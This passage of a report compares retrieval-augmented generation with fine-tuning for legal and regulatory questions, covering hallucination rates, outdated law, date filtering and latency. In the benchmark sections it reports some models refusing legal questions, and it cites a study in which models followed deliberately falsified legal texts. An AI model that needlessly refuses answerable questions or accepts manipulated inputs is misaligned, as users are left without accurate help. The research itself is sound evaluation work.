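Only the last group counts as hallucination. Das and colleagues treat the second group as errors and conclude that generators misread relevant passages more often than they invent facts. But the second group also includes true details that the reference answer omits. GPT-5 gives many details, so just over half of its claims were outside the reference answer. The share that misstated the law could be much lower.

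### How far to trust the counts

The strict rates are the least reliable figures in the table. They should never exceed the ordinary rates, because a contradicted claim is also an unsupported one, but they do in five of the 16 cases, including BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code (16.6% strict, 8.3% ordinary). The two counts apparently use different comparison texts or different checks.

The software is also poor at recognising contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its labels with an expert's. In the GDPR answers, it found one of seven contradictions and wrongly labelled nearly 40 other claims as contradictory. It did better at recognising claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted, but on the civil code only 53% of the claims it labelled this way were correctly labelled.

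The comparison of generators on the civil code has another problem. BM25 should return the same passages whichever model writes the answer, but the passages contained about 65% of the reference claims for Llama and Mixtral and about 91% for the two GPT models. The smaller models apparently received worse passages, which would partly explain their rates of over 40%.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. The Llama systems again did badly. BM25 with GPT-5 no longer did best, and the share of its answers on the civil code with an unsupported claim rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest rates, 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. A system's ranking on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even if both concern the same law.

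Many of the expert's questions contained a false premise. A few questions in the original benchmark do too, including one that asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry, which it does not. Between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers to the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR had an unsupported claim. A benefit claimant could easily ask a similar question, such as how to apply for the write-off that supposedly follows after a year. A system that accepts the premise might describe a procedure that does not exist.

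The best-known figures for commercial products are from 2024, when Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. Das and colleagues cite these figures along with an earlier finding that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. The 2024 figures show that retrieval did not eliminate hallucinations in the products of that time, but they are not error rates for current products.

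### Errors in the search and errors in the writing

An office that wants to reduce errors needs to know where they come from. In their criminal law test, Legal RAG Bench (March 2026), Butler and Butler sort them into three types, checking for each in this order:

1. Hallucination: the passages do not support the answer, even if it is correct.
2. Retrieval error: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong, and the search missed the passage with the right answer.
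3. Reasoning error: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong even though the search found the right passage.

In the ESA example, the invented write-off would be a hallucination. An answer based on section 71 would be a retrieval error if section 71ZB was missing from the prompt, and a reasoning error if it was there. The check for hallucination comes first, so an invented answer counts as a hallucination even if the search failed. The number of retrieval errors therefore leaves out some of the harm done by poor searches.

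The test has 100 questions, so each percentage point in the table is one question.

| Embedding model | Right passage found | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: grounded | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 77 | 96 | 76 | 87 |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 75 | 92 | 73 | 82 |

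Butler and Butler found that the choice of embedding model affected correctness far more than the choice of generator. Their statistical test showed that the difference between the generators could easily be due to chance. They conclude that retrieval causes most errors and sets the limit on how well such systems can perform.

The generator affected whether answers stayed within the passages. GPT-5.2 gave three ungrounded answers with Kanon 2, but 13 and 18 with the weaker embedding models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave more than eight. GPT-5.2 was apparently more likely to add information from outside the passages when they did not help. Some of the ungrounded answers were correct, but a user could not have checked them against the passages.

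A missed passage did not always lead to a wrong answer. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found the right passage for 52 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly, so it answered at least 25 without that passage. Butler and Butler labelled one passage per question as the right one, and another may have contained the same rule.

The conclusion about retrieval also favours Isaacus, the company that Butler and Butler founded, which makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages, which makes the search harder, and did not test keyword search, alone or combined with other methods. They used GPT-5.2 to grade all the answers, including its own, though they report that it was 99% accurate in their review. They have published the questions and code, so competitors can repeat the test.

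Das and colleagues conclude instead that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The conclusions differ partly because their generators varied more in ability than Butler and Butler's two, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5. On the GDPR with keyword search, where the passages were of similar quality, replacing Llama with GPT-5 cut the share of unsupported claims from 4.6% to 1.5%. An office that already has a leading generator should probably look at its search first, while one that runs a small model on its own machines may need to improve both the search and the generator.

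### The University of São Paulo's assistant

Kuratomi and colleagues in São Paulo measured how much a poor search worsens answers by giving the generator the right passage. They had GPT-4 write 592 questions about the university's rules and reword them so that they did not repeat the documents' wording. Their embedding search put the right passage among its first five results for only 30% of the reworded questions. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and the team converted its judgments to a score out of 100.

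| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 13.7 | 3.0 |
| Eight retrieved passages | 22.0 | 17.6 |
| Three passages, including the right one | 54.0 | 46.3 |

The models are old, but the gap between the last two rows shows how much the search limited the system. Failed searches may also have made its answers worse. With eight passages, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2 on the 204 questions for which the search had found the right passage. Since it averaged 22.0 over all 592, it must have scored only about 7 on the others, which is less than the 13.7 it averaged with no passages. Those questions may have been harder, or the irrelevant passages may have misled the model or made it refuse to answer.

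GPT-4's scores are less reliable as a measure of answer quality. It gave Llama's answers about 43, while the team gave the same set-up 88.2 when they marked answers by hand, using only questions whose right passage was in the prompt. GPT-4 may still have ranked the set-ups correctly, but a reader who took its scores as accuracy would think the assistant was wrong more than half the time, when it was mostly right.

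### An official audit in Canada

Few studies compare a public chatbot with the staff it is meant to relieve. Canada's Auditor General, who examines government spending for Parliament, tested both at the Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority. Her office asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The agency paid $18 million for Charlie, and the audit report criticised its replies as brief and lacking context, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025).

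This result is not evidence against either RAG or fine-tuning. Escoto (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, meaning it gave prepared answers instead of generating them with a language model. The test also had only six questions, and two correct answers out of six give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78% for Charlie's true accuracy.

The results for staff are based on more evidence. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports 167 test calls between February and May 2025. Agents gave accurate answers to 17% of questions about individual taxes, 56% about benefits and 54% about business taxes. They gave complete answers to only 33% of questions about benefits and 31% about business taxes. A chatbot that makes mistakes could therefore still be an improvement on the telephone service, though callers can ask an agent to explain an answer.

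The agency replaced Charlie with a generative version in November 2025. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a summary of press reports, says the new version scored about 90% in the agency's pre-release tests. It also says that other public AI tools answered five of the auditors' six questions correctly. That is promising for general models, but six questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

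### Which rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest within a single study, if every system received the same questions and passages and was marked the same way. The Milan results for untrained models with and without retrieval meet this condition on the questions with a source, as do the Legal RAG Bench results for the three embedding models.

Rates from different studies usually measure different things. The 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools overlaps with the 8% to 48% from Das and colleagues, but the systems weren't necessarily equally reliable, because Magesh and colleagues count hallucinations by a stricter, legal standard. Subtracting either rate from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable with the 90% accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, whose assessors also mark down incomplete answers.

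The choice of questions can change a rate even when the system and the definition stay the same. In the Milan test, half the questions had no source in the index, and these questions accounted for 21% of the answers Gemma gave and 42% of those Llama gave. If only one question in ten had no source and the models behaved the same way, these shares would fall to about 3% and 7%. An office therefore needs to know what share of its users' questions its documents can answer before applying a published rate to its own service.

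Rates of unsupported claims are not a valid way to compare RAG with fine-tuning without retrieval, because every answer given without retrieved text counts as unsupported, even when it is correct. A fair comparison has to check both methods' answers against the law and count refusals separately. The Milan thesis came close to this, but it did not publish the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the questions that retrieval could answer.

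## What happens when a rule changes

The German tenant's emailed objection in February 2025 depended on a recent amendment to section 574b of the Civil Code, which replaced the requirement for a signed letter with one for "text form", which includes email. A model that has the old wording will get his case wrong.

Prior and colleagues measured how often models make such errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions and answers from dated versions of six German statutes on civil, criminal, tax, building and commercial matters. Two law students and a lawyer then rejected more than half of them, often because the amendment had changed only the wording or because both versions led to the same result. The remaining 312 questions are of three kinds:

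- 115 depend on an amendment made after 1 November 2024, when the training data of the models tested on them had ended;
- 113 depend on an older version of one provision, as in the case of the blood sample from March 2017;
- 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

One question of the last kind concerns an auditor who carelessly approved false accounts in March 2020, which cost the company €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code limited the auditor's liability to €1 million. Today's limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

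The team tested each model closed-book, with web search, and with two versions of RAG. Both RAG versions take the date from the question, keep only the legal text valid on that date, and have the model name the relevant statute. One version then runs an embedding search, while the other lets the model choose from the statute's table of contents. An LLM judge scored the answers, and the team checked its marks against an expert's. The table shows the percentage of answers to questions about new amendments that received full marks.

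| Model | Set-up | Outcome | Version of the law | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Closed-book | 40.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| | Web search | 47.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| | RAG, embedding search | 83.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| | RAG, table of contents | 83.5 | 73.0 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Closed-book | 24.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| | Web search | 63.5 | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| | RAG, embedding search | 87.0 | 70.4 | 51.3 |
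| | RAG, table of contents | 83.5 | 71.3 | 49.6 |

Closed-book answers reached the right outcome in 24% to 40% of cases, web search in 47% to 63%, and RAG with a date filter in 83% to 87%. The two RAG versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that restricting the search to the right period mattered more than the search method.

Prior and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model, so their closed-book results show how models perform without updated weights, but not how well they would do after training on the amendments. The models they tested are also old. A model with a training cut-off of June 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, has probably learned the January 2025 rule, but it will have the same problem with amendments made since June.

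### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a model could get about half of them right by guessing, which inflates the closed-book scores. GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 questions, but it got full marks for applying the right version of the rule on only 16 and for its reasoning on none.

Both models did worse than guessing because the questions are designed so that the old rule gives the wrong outcome. Claude's score was low partly because it refused 22 questions. It was right on 28 of the other 93, or 30%. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. The closed-book prompt contained no legal texts, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have refused every question, but GPT-5.1 refused none.

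RAG also did less well on reasoning than on outcomes, and only about half of its answers got full marks for reasoning. The right outcome may satisfy a tenant who wants to know whether the email counts, but a lawyer who has to defend the answers would need to correct many of them.

### Old facts, new law

The team put the questions about older law to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were among the best models at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes.

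| Model | Provisions needed | Closed-book | Web search | RAG, embedding search | RAG, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| | Several | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| | Several | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| | Several | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

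RAG again did best, but its lead was smaller than on the new amendments. GPT-5.2 scored lower partly because, with embedding search, it refused 20 of the 84 questions that needed several provisions. It answered 75% of the rest correctly, about the same rate as Claude, which refused none. DeepSeek rarely refused, so refusals don't explain its low scores. Each model has to name the relevant statute before the search begins, and a weaker model like DeepSeek may name the wrong one.

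Web search did not help GPT-5.2. Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014 and found that web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (out of 1) on the more recent half. No other set-up showed a significant difference between the two halves. The researchers suspect that search engines favour newer pages, so they return the current wording even when a question is about an earlier year.

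The paper calls its evidence of recency bias mixed, but comparing the two halves of the question set is not a good test of whether a model prefers current law. Every question in both halves requires a superseded version of the law, so a model that always applied today's law would do badly on both.

A Chinese study, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), made the more direct comparison. It used court judgments from 2022 to 2024, shortly after the Civil Code of 2021 replaced several older statutes. The courts applied the new code in half of the cases and the older statutes in the other half, usually because the events took place before 2021. Nine models were given the facts and claims and had to name the provisions that applied. Huang and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the provisions and versions it named matched the court's.

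All nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed. The models had the relevant knowledge. When shown a provision, they could tell whether it came from the code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of general questions about when the new code applies to earlier events.

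Most models did better when the prompt included a reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, though the reminder gave no rule for choosing a version of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's best score rose from 0.24 to 0.47. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1. An office can easily add such a reminder, but it would still need to supply the right text.

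Li and colleagues had trained one of the nine models, LegalOne-8B, extensively on Chinese law. It scored 0.09 on the old-law cases without the reminder and 0.28 with it. The training, which was designed to help the model recall provisions and apply them to facts, had therefore not taught it to choose between versions of a law.

### Training on the new rule

A fine-tuned model becomes outdated when rules change between training runs, and retraining adds the new wording without reliably removing the old. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese provisions as they stood after each of 13 amendments between 2000 and 2025. All the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. A model may therefore give an outdated rule when asked about current law and a more recent rule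 when asked about the law in 2005.

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing fine-tuning with retrieval after a legal change. Law students invented changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. For each change, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a set of facts, with a correct answer that differed under the new article. The researchers then updated four models in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them, a general model with 13 billion weights and a legal model with seven billion.

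| Update | Baichuan2: recites the new article | Baichuan2: applies it | LegalAID: recites the new article | LegalAID: applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 42.2 | 1.1 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 76.7 | 44.4 | 93.9 | 40.0 |
| Retrieval by keyword (BM25) | 7.2 | 45.0 | 17.2 | 35.0 |
| New article placed in the prompt | 32.2 | 64.4 | 50.6 | 43.9 |

Fine-tuning taught both models to recite the new articles but hardly improved their answers to factual questions, partly because the training examples only covered recitation. Another method, which also trained on questions and answers that the model had generated about each article, raised Baichuan2's score on the factual questions to 46.7%. Later methods that train on many paraphrases might do better, but their tests did not use amended statutes.

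Retrieval did no better than fine-tuning. The search index contained both versions of every changed article, labelled "previous version" and "latest version", and the search returned three of about 110,000 documents. Baichuan2 gained 22 points when the researchers put the right article in the prompt, so it could use the new rule when given the text. The scores do not show whether the search usually missed the article or found its old version.

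These models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But *LawShift*, a newer Chinese benchmark, supports the same concern. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that leading models tested on *LawShift* fell back on outdated concepts from their training when they had to apply amended provisions.

### How an index goes out of date

An index can hold old text until someone updates it. GOV.UK Chat avoids most of this delay by updating its index automatically, which matters because its collection changes daily, according to the Government Digital Service. A university's index could fall months behind if a clerk uploads new regulations by hand. Any system that stores answers for reuse must also delete those that relied on the old text.

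Even an index that updates quickly can return an old rule if its source is out of date. GOV.UK Chat retrieves guidance, so after Parliament changes a rule, the chatbot will give the old one until a civil servant rewrites the page. An index of legislation avoids that wait, but *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that amendments state only what changes. Somebody has to work each one into the full text before a search can return the current rule. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past consolidated versions of its laws, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website.

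Laws often take effect some time after publication, so a system that adds a new provision to its index on the day it appears may apply it before it is in force. Section 71ZB, for example, came into force in stages over nine months.

If developers add the new version of a provision without removing or dating the old one, the system may retrieve either version or both. The two versions of section 574b, for example, differ by only a few words, so an embedding model will probably give them almost the same score. Deleting the old version solves this for questions about current law, but the system then cannot correctly answer questions about earlier law.

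*NitiBench+*, a Thai study by Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), collected 1,670 cases from three courts and measured how much keeping only the current text of the law harms a model's answers. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the old text also rejected the claim, but the same model granted it when given the current text. The citation in the wrong answer looked correct because the section number had not changed.

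The researchers gave 13 models the provisions that the courts had cited, in either the version in force at the time or the current version. On a ten-point scale based on Thai bar exams, using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 for amended provisions. It lowered the score by 0.79 for provisions that had since been repealed, because the current text contained nothing to apply. Switching a search tool's index from current law to the law in force at the time recovered some of these points, but only for models that used the search.

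These losses are much smaller than the differences in the German test. Prior and colleagues kept only questions whose outcome changed with the amendment, whereas the Thai questions come from ordinary disputes. In 331 of the 759 Thai cases involving amended law, only the wording had changed, and using the current text did no harm. In the other 428, the rule itself had changed, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. The German results are a better guide to how a system handles important amendments, while the Thai results are a better guide to the average harm over many cases.

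Missing or incorrect dates are another problem. If the record for a repealed provision has no end date, the system will treat the provision as current indefinitely, and the generator is unlikely to detect the error. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal texts altered in several ways, including changes to the dates when rules took effect. Models tended to rely on the altered texts even though the prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material, and larger models were more susceptible. The researchers designed these alterations to mislead, so accidental errors may do less damage, but an office should not rely on the generator to catch them.

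### Searching the law of a particular date

A date filter removes the wrong versions before the search ranks anything. Developers store every version of a provision separately, with the date it took effect and the date it ceased to apply. For a question about date d, the system keeps a version only if

start ≤ d < end

The current version has no end date until another replaces it. For section 574b, the database would contain these two records:

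| Form required for the objection | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Written, with a signature | Earlier reform | 1 January 2025 |
| Text form, including email | 1 January 2025 | None |

The filter removes the first record if the tenant emailed on 20 February 2025, and the second if he emailed on 20 December 2024. Only one of the two texts can then be retrieved, so their similarity does not matter. When Prior and colleagues switched off the filter for some of their questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

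The filter requires a collection that includes old versions. The Thai researchers' collection contains 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections, an average of almost four versions each. Britain, Australia and Canada publish statutes as they stood on past dates, which makes such a collection easier to build there. A university would probably have to build its own from old copies of its regulations.

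A more common problem is that users often leave out the date. The German questions all contained one, so the 83% to 87% applies only to users who say when the events happened. A question like "The office overpaid me, must I pay it back?" contains no date to filter by. If the system uses today's date, it will answer correctly about a current award but may apply the wrong law to an overpayment from years ago. It would be safer to ask when the payments were made, or to give both rules and the date of the change.

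A question can also contain several dates, and software that extracts one may choose the wrong one. In the ESA case, the lecturer claimed in April 2020, the overpayments ran from May 2020 to November 2021, and the tribunals ruled later. Huang and colleagues give the example of a dispute over a 2016 guarantee that was decided in 2023 but may fall under the law of 2016. China also makes exceptions to the rule against retroactive law, for example where the older law had a gap, and a date filter cannot decide whether an exception applies.

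For this reason, *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) separates two searches in its design for legal databases. One returns the version that was formally valid on a given date, and the other returns the version that applied to events on that date. The results can differ if a new law has transitional provisions that leave older cases under the previous rules. To support the second search, somebody has to read these provisions and record their effect.

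Training can help a model choose the date. Fan and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights to search the web and a database of 16 Chinese statutes in all their past versions. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers without specifying the steps. The trained model included a date in 502 of its searches, compared with 97 to 227 for other search models built on the same base.

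One test case concerned an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. A web search showed that the rule on notarised wills had changed in 2021. The date filter then returned the old Inheritance Law, under which an audio recording could not override a notarised will. The other systems applied the current code and reached the opposite conclusion.

The trained model scored 96.7 out of 100 for reciting provisions in the right version, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 63.3 without a search. A gap is expected because the trained model could look up the text. On the other six tasks, the two models' averages were almost equal, at 49.1 and 48.4, though DeepSeek's model is far larger. Training a model to search by date is promising for an office whose rules change often, because that skill remains useful after an amendment.

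### How much of the law is out of date

A simple calculation shows how the frequency of updates affects the amount of outdated text. Suppose a provision changes at random moments, on average r times a year, and the system receives a fresh copy of the law every T years. The chance that the provision has not changed s years after an update is e^(−rs). Averaging over all moments between two updates gives the chance that the stored text is out of date:

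P = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

For small values of rT, this is close to rT ÷ 2, because the average copy is half an interval old. If a provision changes once every five years (r = 0.2), the system's copy is out of date 9.4% of the time with yearly retraining and 0.03% of the time with nightly indexing.

The formula assumes that each update contains the law of that day. Training and testing a model take time, however, and guidance can lag behind legislation. If every update is already L years old when it reaches users, the chance becomes

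P = 1 − e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

The table shows both results for r = 0.2.

| Update | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| Quarterly | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Weekly | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Nightly | 0.03% | 4.9% |

If an office takes three months to rewrite its guidance after a law changes, a nightly index of that guidance is out of date 4.9% of the time, which is worse than a model retrained every quarter on the law then in force. The office would therefore gain more from rewriting the guidance sooner than from updating the index every hour.

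The right value of r varies greatly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked an earlier set of questions, mainly on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, and found that 2.3% of its citations had gone out of date in two years. At that rate (r = 0.012), yearly retraining would leave only 0.6% out of date. For stable codes like this one, an argument against fine-tuning needs a reason other than the speed of updates.

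Most answers depend on several provisions, though, and a change to any of them can make the answer wrong. If an answer depends on three provisions that change independently at r = 0.2, the combined rate is 0.6 and the figure for yearly retraining rises from 9.4% to 25%. The 25% figure is probably too high, because one act often amends several related provisions at once. Half of the Thai court decisions from the 2010s cited at least one section that changed within five years, or a rate of about 0.14 per decision.

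The share of wrong answers can be higher than the share of outdated provisions because people ask more questions about rules that have just changed. Suppose that users ask three times as many questions about each outdated provision as about each unchanged one. With yearly retraining, 9.4% of provisions would then account for 24% of questions:

(3 × 0.094) ÷ (3 × 0.094 + 0.906) = 0.24

Some of those answers would still be right, because not every amendment changes the result. If 56% of amendments changed the rule, as in the Thai cases, about 13% of all answers would rely on a rule that no longer applied. With nightly indexing and no delay, the figure would be under 0.1%. The factor of three is an assumption, but an office could estimate it by comparing how many questions it receives before and after an amendment.

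The formula also assumes that changes come at random, but benefit rates and tax thresholds often change on the same date each year. An office that retrained its model just after the new rates took effect would have the right figures for the whole year. One that retrained a month earlier, using only the rates then in force, would have the wrong figures for 11 months out of 12.

### Old models and new documents

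Even if the index is current, the models that search and read it may be years old. The evidence suggests that old models matter much less than old text. Dige, Willes and Emerson, in *Evaluating RAG System Performance*, compared two versions of GPT-4 on questions about news from September to December 2023. One version's training data ended in April 2023, before the events, and the other's in December. Without retrieval, the older version scored 0.292 and the newer one 0.377. With retrieval, they scored 0.500 and 0.514, so the retrieved documents closed most of the gap.

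News articles usually add facts, while an amendment contradicts a rule that the model may have learned, so a model trained before the change might have more trouble with law than with news. In the German tests, however, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually reached the right outcome when they received the new text, although both had finished training before the amendments. Fine-tuning could make a model less likely to rely on the supplied text, as Goyal and colleagues found when they trained models on examples that did not require it.

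Dige and colleagues also tested whether an embedding model needs training on new documents. They trained one on judgments that the Ontario Superior Court issued between April and August 2024, then asked questions about judgments from September. With a Llama generator that had not been fine-tuned, the system scored 0.524 with the original embedding model and 0.537 with the trained one, a difference well within the margin of error. With a fine-tuned generator, training the embedding model lowered the score from 0.580 to 0.552. The original embedding model could evidently handle judgments written after its training.

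A new statute may be harder to retrieve than a new judgment if it introduces terms that were not in the embedding model's training data, such as the name of a new benefit. Keyword search can match such a name exactly, which is another reason to combine it with embedding search.

### An adapter for each period

*LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) automates keeping a separate adapter for each period. The system trains on court judgments in date order, one adapter at a time. When the current adapter becomes unusually bad at predicting new text, the system freezes it and starts another. To process a document, the system merges the adapters, giving more weight to those trained on text similar to the document.

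Santosh and Vuong tested this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from 1960 to 2022. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.22 when they retrained the whole model on each new document, 2.53 with a single adapter and 2.46 with the growing set of adapters. Retraining the whole model while repeating some older documents did about as well, at 2.45. Most of the improvement therefore came from preserving what the model had already learned, and using several adapters added little.

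*ChronosLex* (2024) also found that training on legal documents in date order could make a model fit recent material too closely, and that methods for limiting forgetting reduced the problem. But *ChronosLex* tested how well models classify documents, and *LexTempus* tested how well GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicts text. Neither tested whether a model could state the rule in force on a given date.

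*LexTempus*'s method of choosing adapters might not suit such questions, because it merges them by text similarity, and the old and new versions of section 574b cover the same subject in nearly the same words. The system could combine an adapter that learned the signature rule with one that learned the email rule.

Selecting a single adapter by date would prevent that, but answers could still draw on law from other periods that the original model had learned. *TiMoE* (2025) avoids this by training a separate model from scratch for each period, which would be far too expensive for most public bodies.

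## How long each method makes the user wait

RAG searches for the rules and reads them again for every question, while a fine-tuned closed-book model skips both steps. Lovin takes the usual view that RAG has higher latency (the time from sending a question to receiving the answer) because it retrieves text before responding. How much this matters depends on how long the other steps take.

### The parts of the delay

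For one question on an otherwise idle machine, the delay is approximately

T = routing + search + (input tokens ÷ reading speed) + (output tokens ÷ writing speed) + safety checks

Routing means classifying the question and deciding how to handle it. The input tokens include the question, the instructions and the retrieved passages. The output tokens include any reasoning the model generates before its answer, even if the user never sees it. A model processes input tokens in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time, so it processes input much faster than it generates output.

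A simple search adds little to the wait. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) measured 0.10 seconds per question for BM25 keyword search, and 0.50 to 2.01 seconds for systems that could also rewrite the question, search several times or re-rank the results. In *ShiftRAG* (2026), a system tested on general-knowledge questions took 0.13 seconds to embed the question, 0.02 seconds to search and 2.64 seconds to produce the answer. Search time grows with the size of the collection, but more slowly. When *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) expanded a collection from 5,000 to 50,000 documents, a standard system's 95th-percentile search time rose by about 87%.

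Safety checks take longer when a model has to write text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small fine-tuned model that looks for malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. One check took 0.40 seconds, or 0.29 with faster software, mostly because the model wrote an explanation of about 36 words before its verdict.

### Timings from the Uzbek legal assistant

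The Uzbek assistant built by Danielyan and colleagues provides the most useful timings for legal text. It needs 50 passages per question, or 55,000 to 90,000 tokens, because many articles cite the same statute and a short list of results tends to contain these cross-references instead of the governing text. The team timed two generators on the same hardware with 504 test questions. The table shows median times and median output lengths.

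| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 2.4 s | 14.7 s |
| Total time | 29.7 s | 63.9 s |
| Writing speed, tokens per second | 171 | 18 |
| Output tokens | 4,944 | 736 |

Qwen finished sooner than Gemma even though it generated almost seven times as much text, including its reasoning. Qwen uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, while Gemma uses all 31 billion.

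The time to first token, the wait before the model's output begins, includes reading the retrieved law. Even if reading took all of that time, leaving the law out of the prompt would shorten the total wait by only about 8% with Qwen (2.4 ÷ 29.7) and 23% with Gemma (14.7 ÷ 63.9). The model spends most of the remaining time writing its output.

The actual time saved could be somewhat larger, because a long prompt also makes each token of the answer slower to generate. The model processes stored information about all earlier tokens to generate the next one, which takes longer after 60,000 tokens of law than after a one-line question. The published timings do not measure this effect separately.

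The medians do not add up exactly either. The formula gives 31.3 seconds for Qwen (2.4 + 4,944 ÷ 171) and 55.6 for Gemma (14.7 + 736 ÷ 18), compared with measured totals of 29.7 and 63.9. The question with the median reading time is usually not the one with the median answer length. But the formula is accurate enough to compare the effects of different changes:

| Change | Qwen3.6, calculated | Gemma 4 31B, calculated |
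|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 s | 55.6 s |
| Half as many passages | 30.1 s | 48.2 s |
| No passages | 28.9 s | 40.9 s |
| Half as much output | 16.9 s | 35.1 s |

For both models, halving the output would save more time than removing the law altogether. But part of Qwen's output is reasoning, and cutting it could make the answers worse.

Danielyan and colleagues made Qwen generate text about 1.2 times as fast without changing its quality. An additional part of the model predicts the next two tokens, and the model checks both predictions together instead of producing each token in turn.

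### GOV.UK Chat and answers that appear as the model writes

GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. The Government Digital Service has not published a breakdown of this time, but it says that the newest models are more powerful and slower than earlier ones, and that it puts accuracy ahead of speed. Users found the wait acceptable. In a separate study, 144 people gave feedback on answers at four speeds and in three response modes, and satisfaction rose when the Service simulated faster answers. The Service has not published the scores for each speed, so it is unclear how much faster the chatbot would need to be for users to notice.

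The Service is considering streaming, which displays the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest. The full answer arrives no sooner, but the user can start reading earlier. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) likewise notes that its timings can overstate the wait users perceive because they measure the whole response.

Streaming tested well with GOV.UK Chat's users, but it conflicts with the final guardrail, which checks a complete draft before the user sees it. If a streamed answer took six seconds to write and one second to check, a user could read a bad first sentence for seven seconds before the system withdrew it. The Service says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails to allow streaming, which would take substantial work.

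A redesigned system could check each sentence before displaying it. This could catch unsuitable language but would work less well for errors that depend on the rest of the answer. For example, a checker given only the firm "No" at the start of the chatbot's winter fuel answer could not determine whether the necessary caveat would follow.

Streaming also helps less with a model that reasons before answering. Qwen's 2.4 seconds is the time until it starts writing, and if the service hides the reasoning, the user waits longer for the first word of the answer.

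### Whether fine-tuning is faster

No published study appears to have compared the response times of a fine-tuned closed-book model and a RAG system on regulatory text under the same conditions. The Milan thesis on energy rules compared both methods, but Pellegrini ran the fine-tuned models on a supercomputer and the others on a commercial cloud service, so their response times would not have been comparable.

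*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurements. It tested models on 50 questions about American radio spectrum rules, but none of the models had been fine-tuned on those rules.

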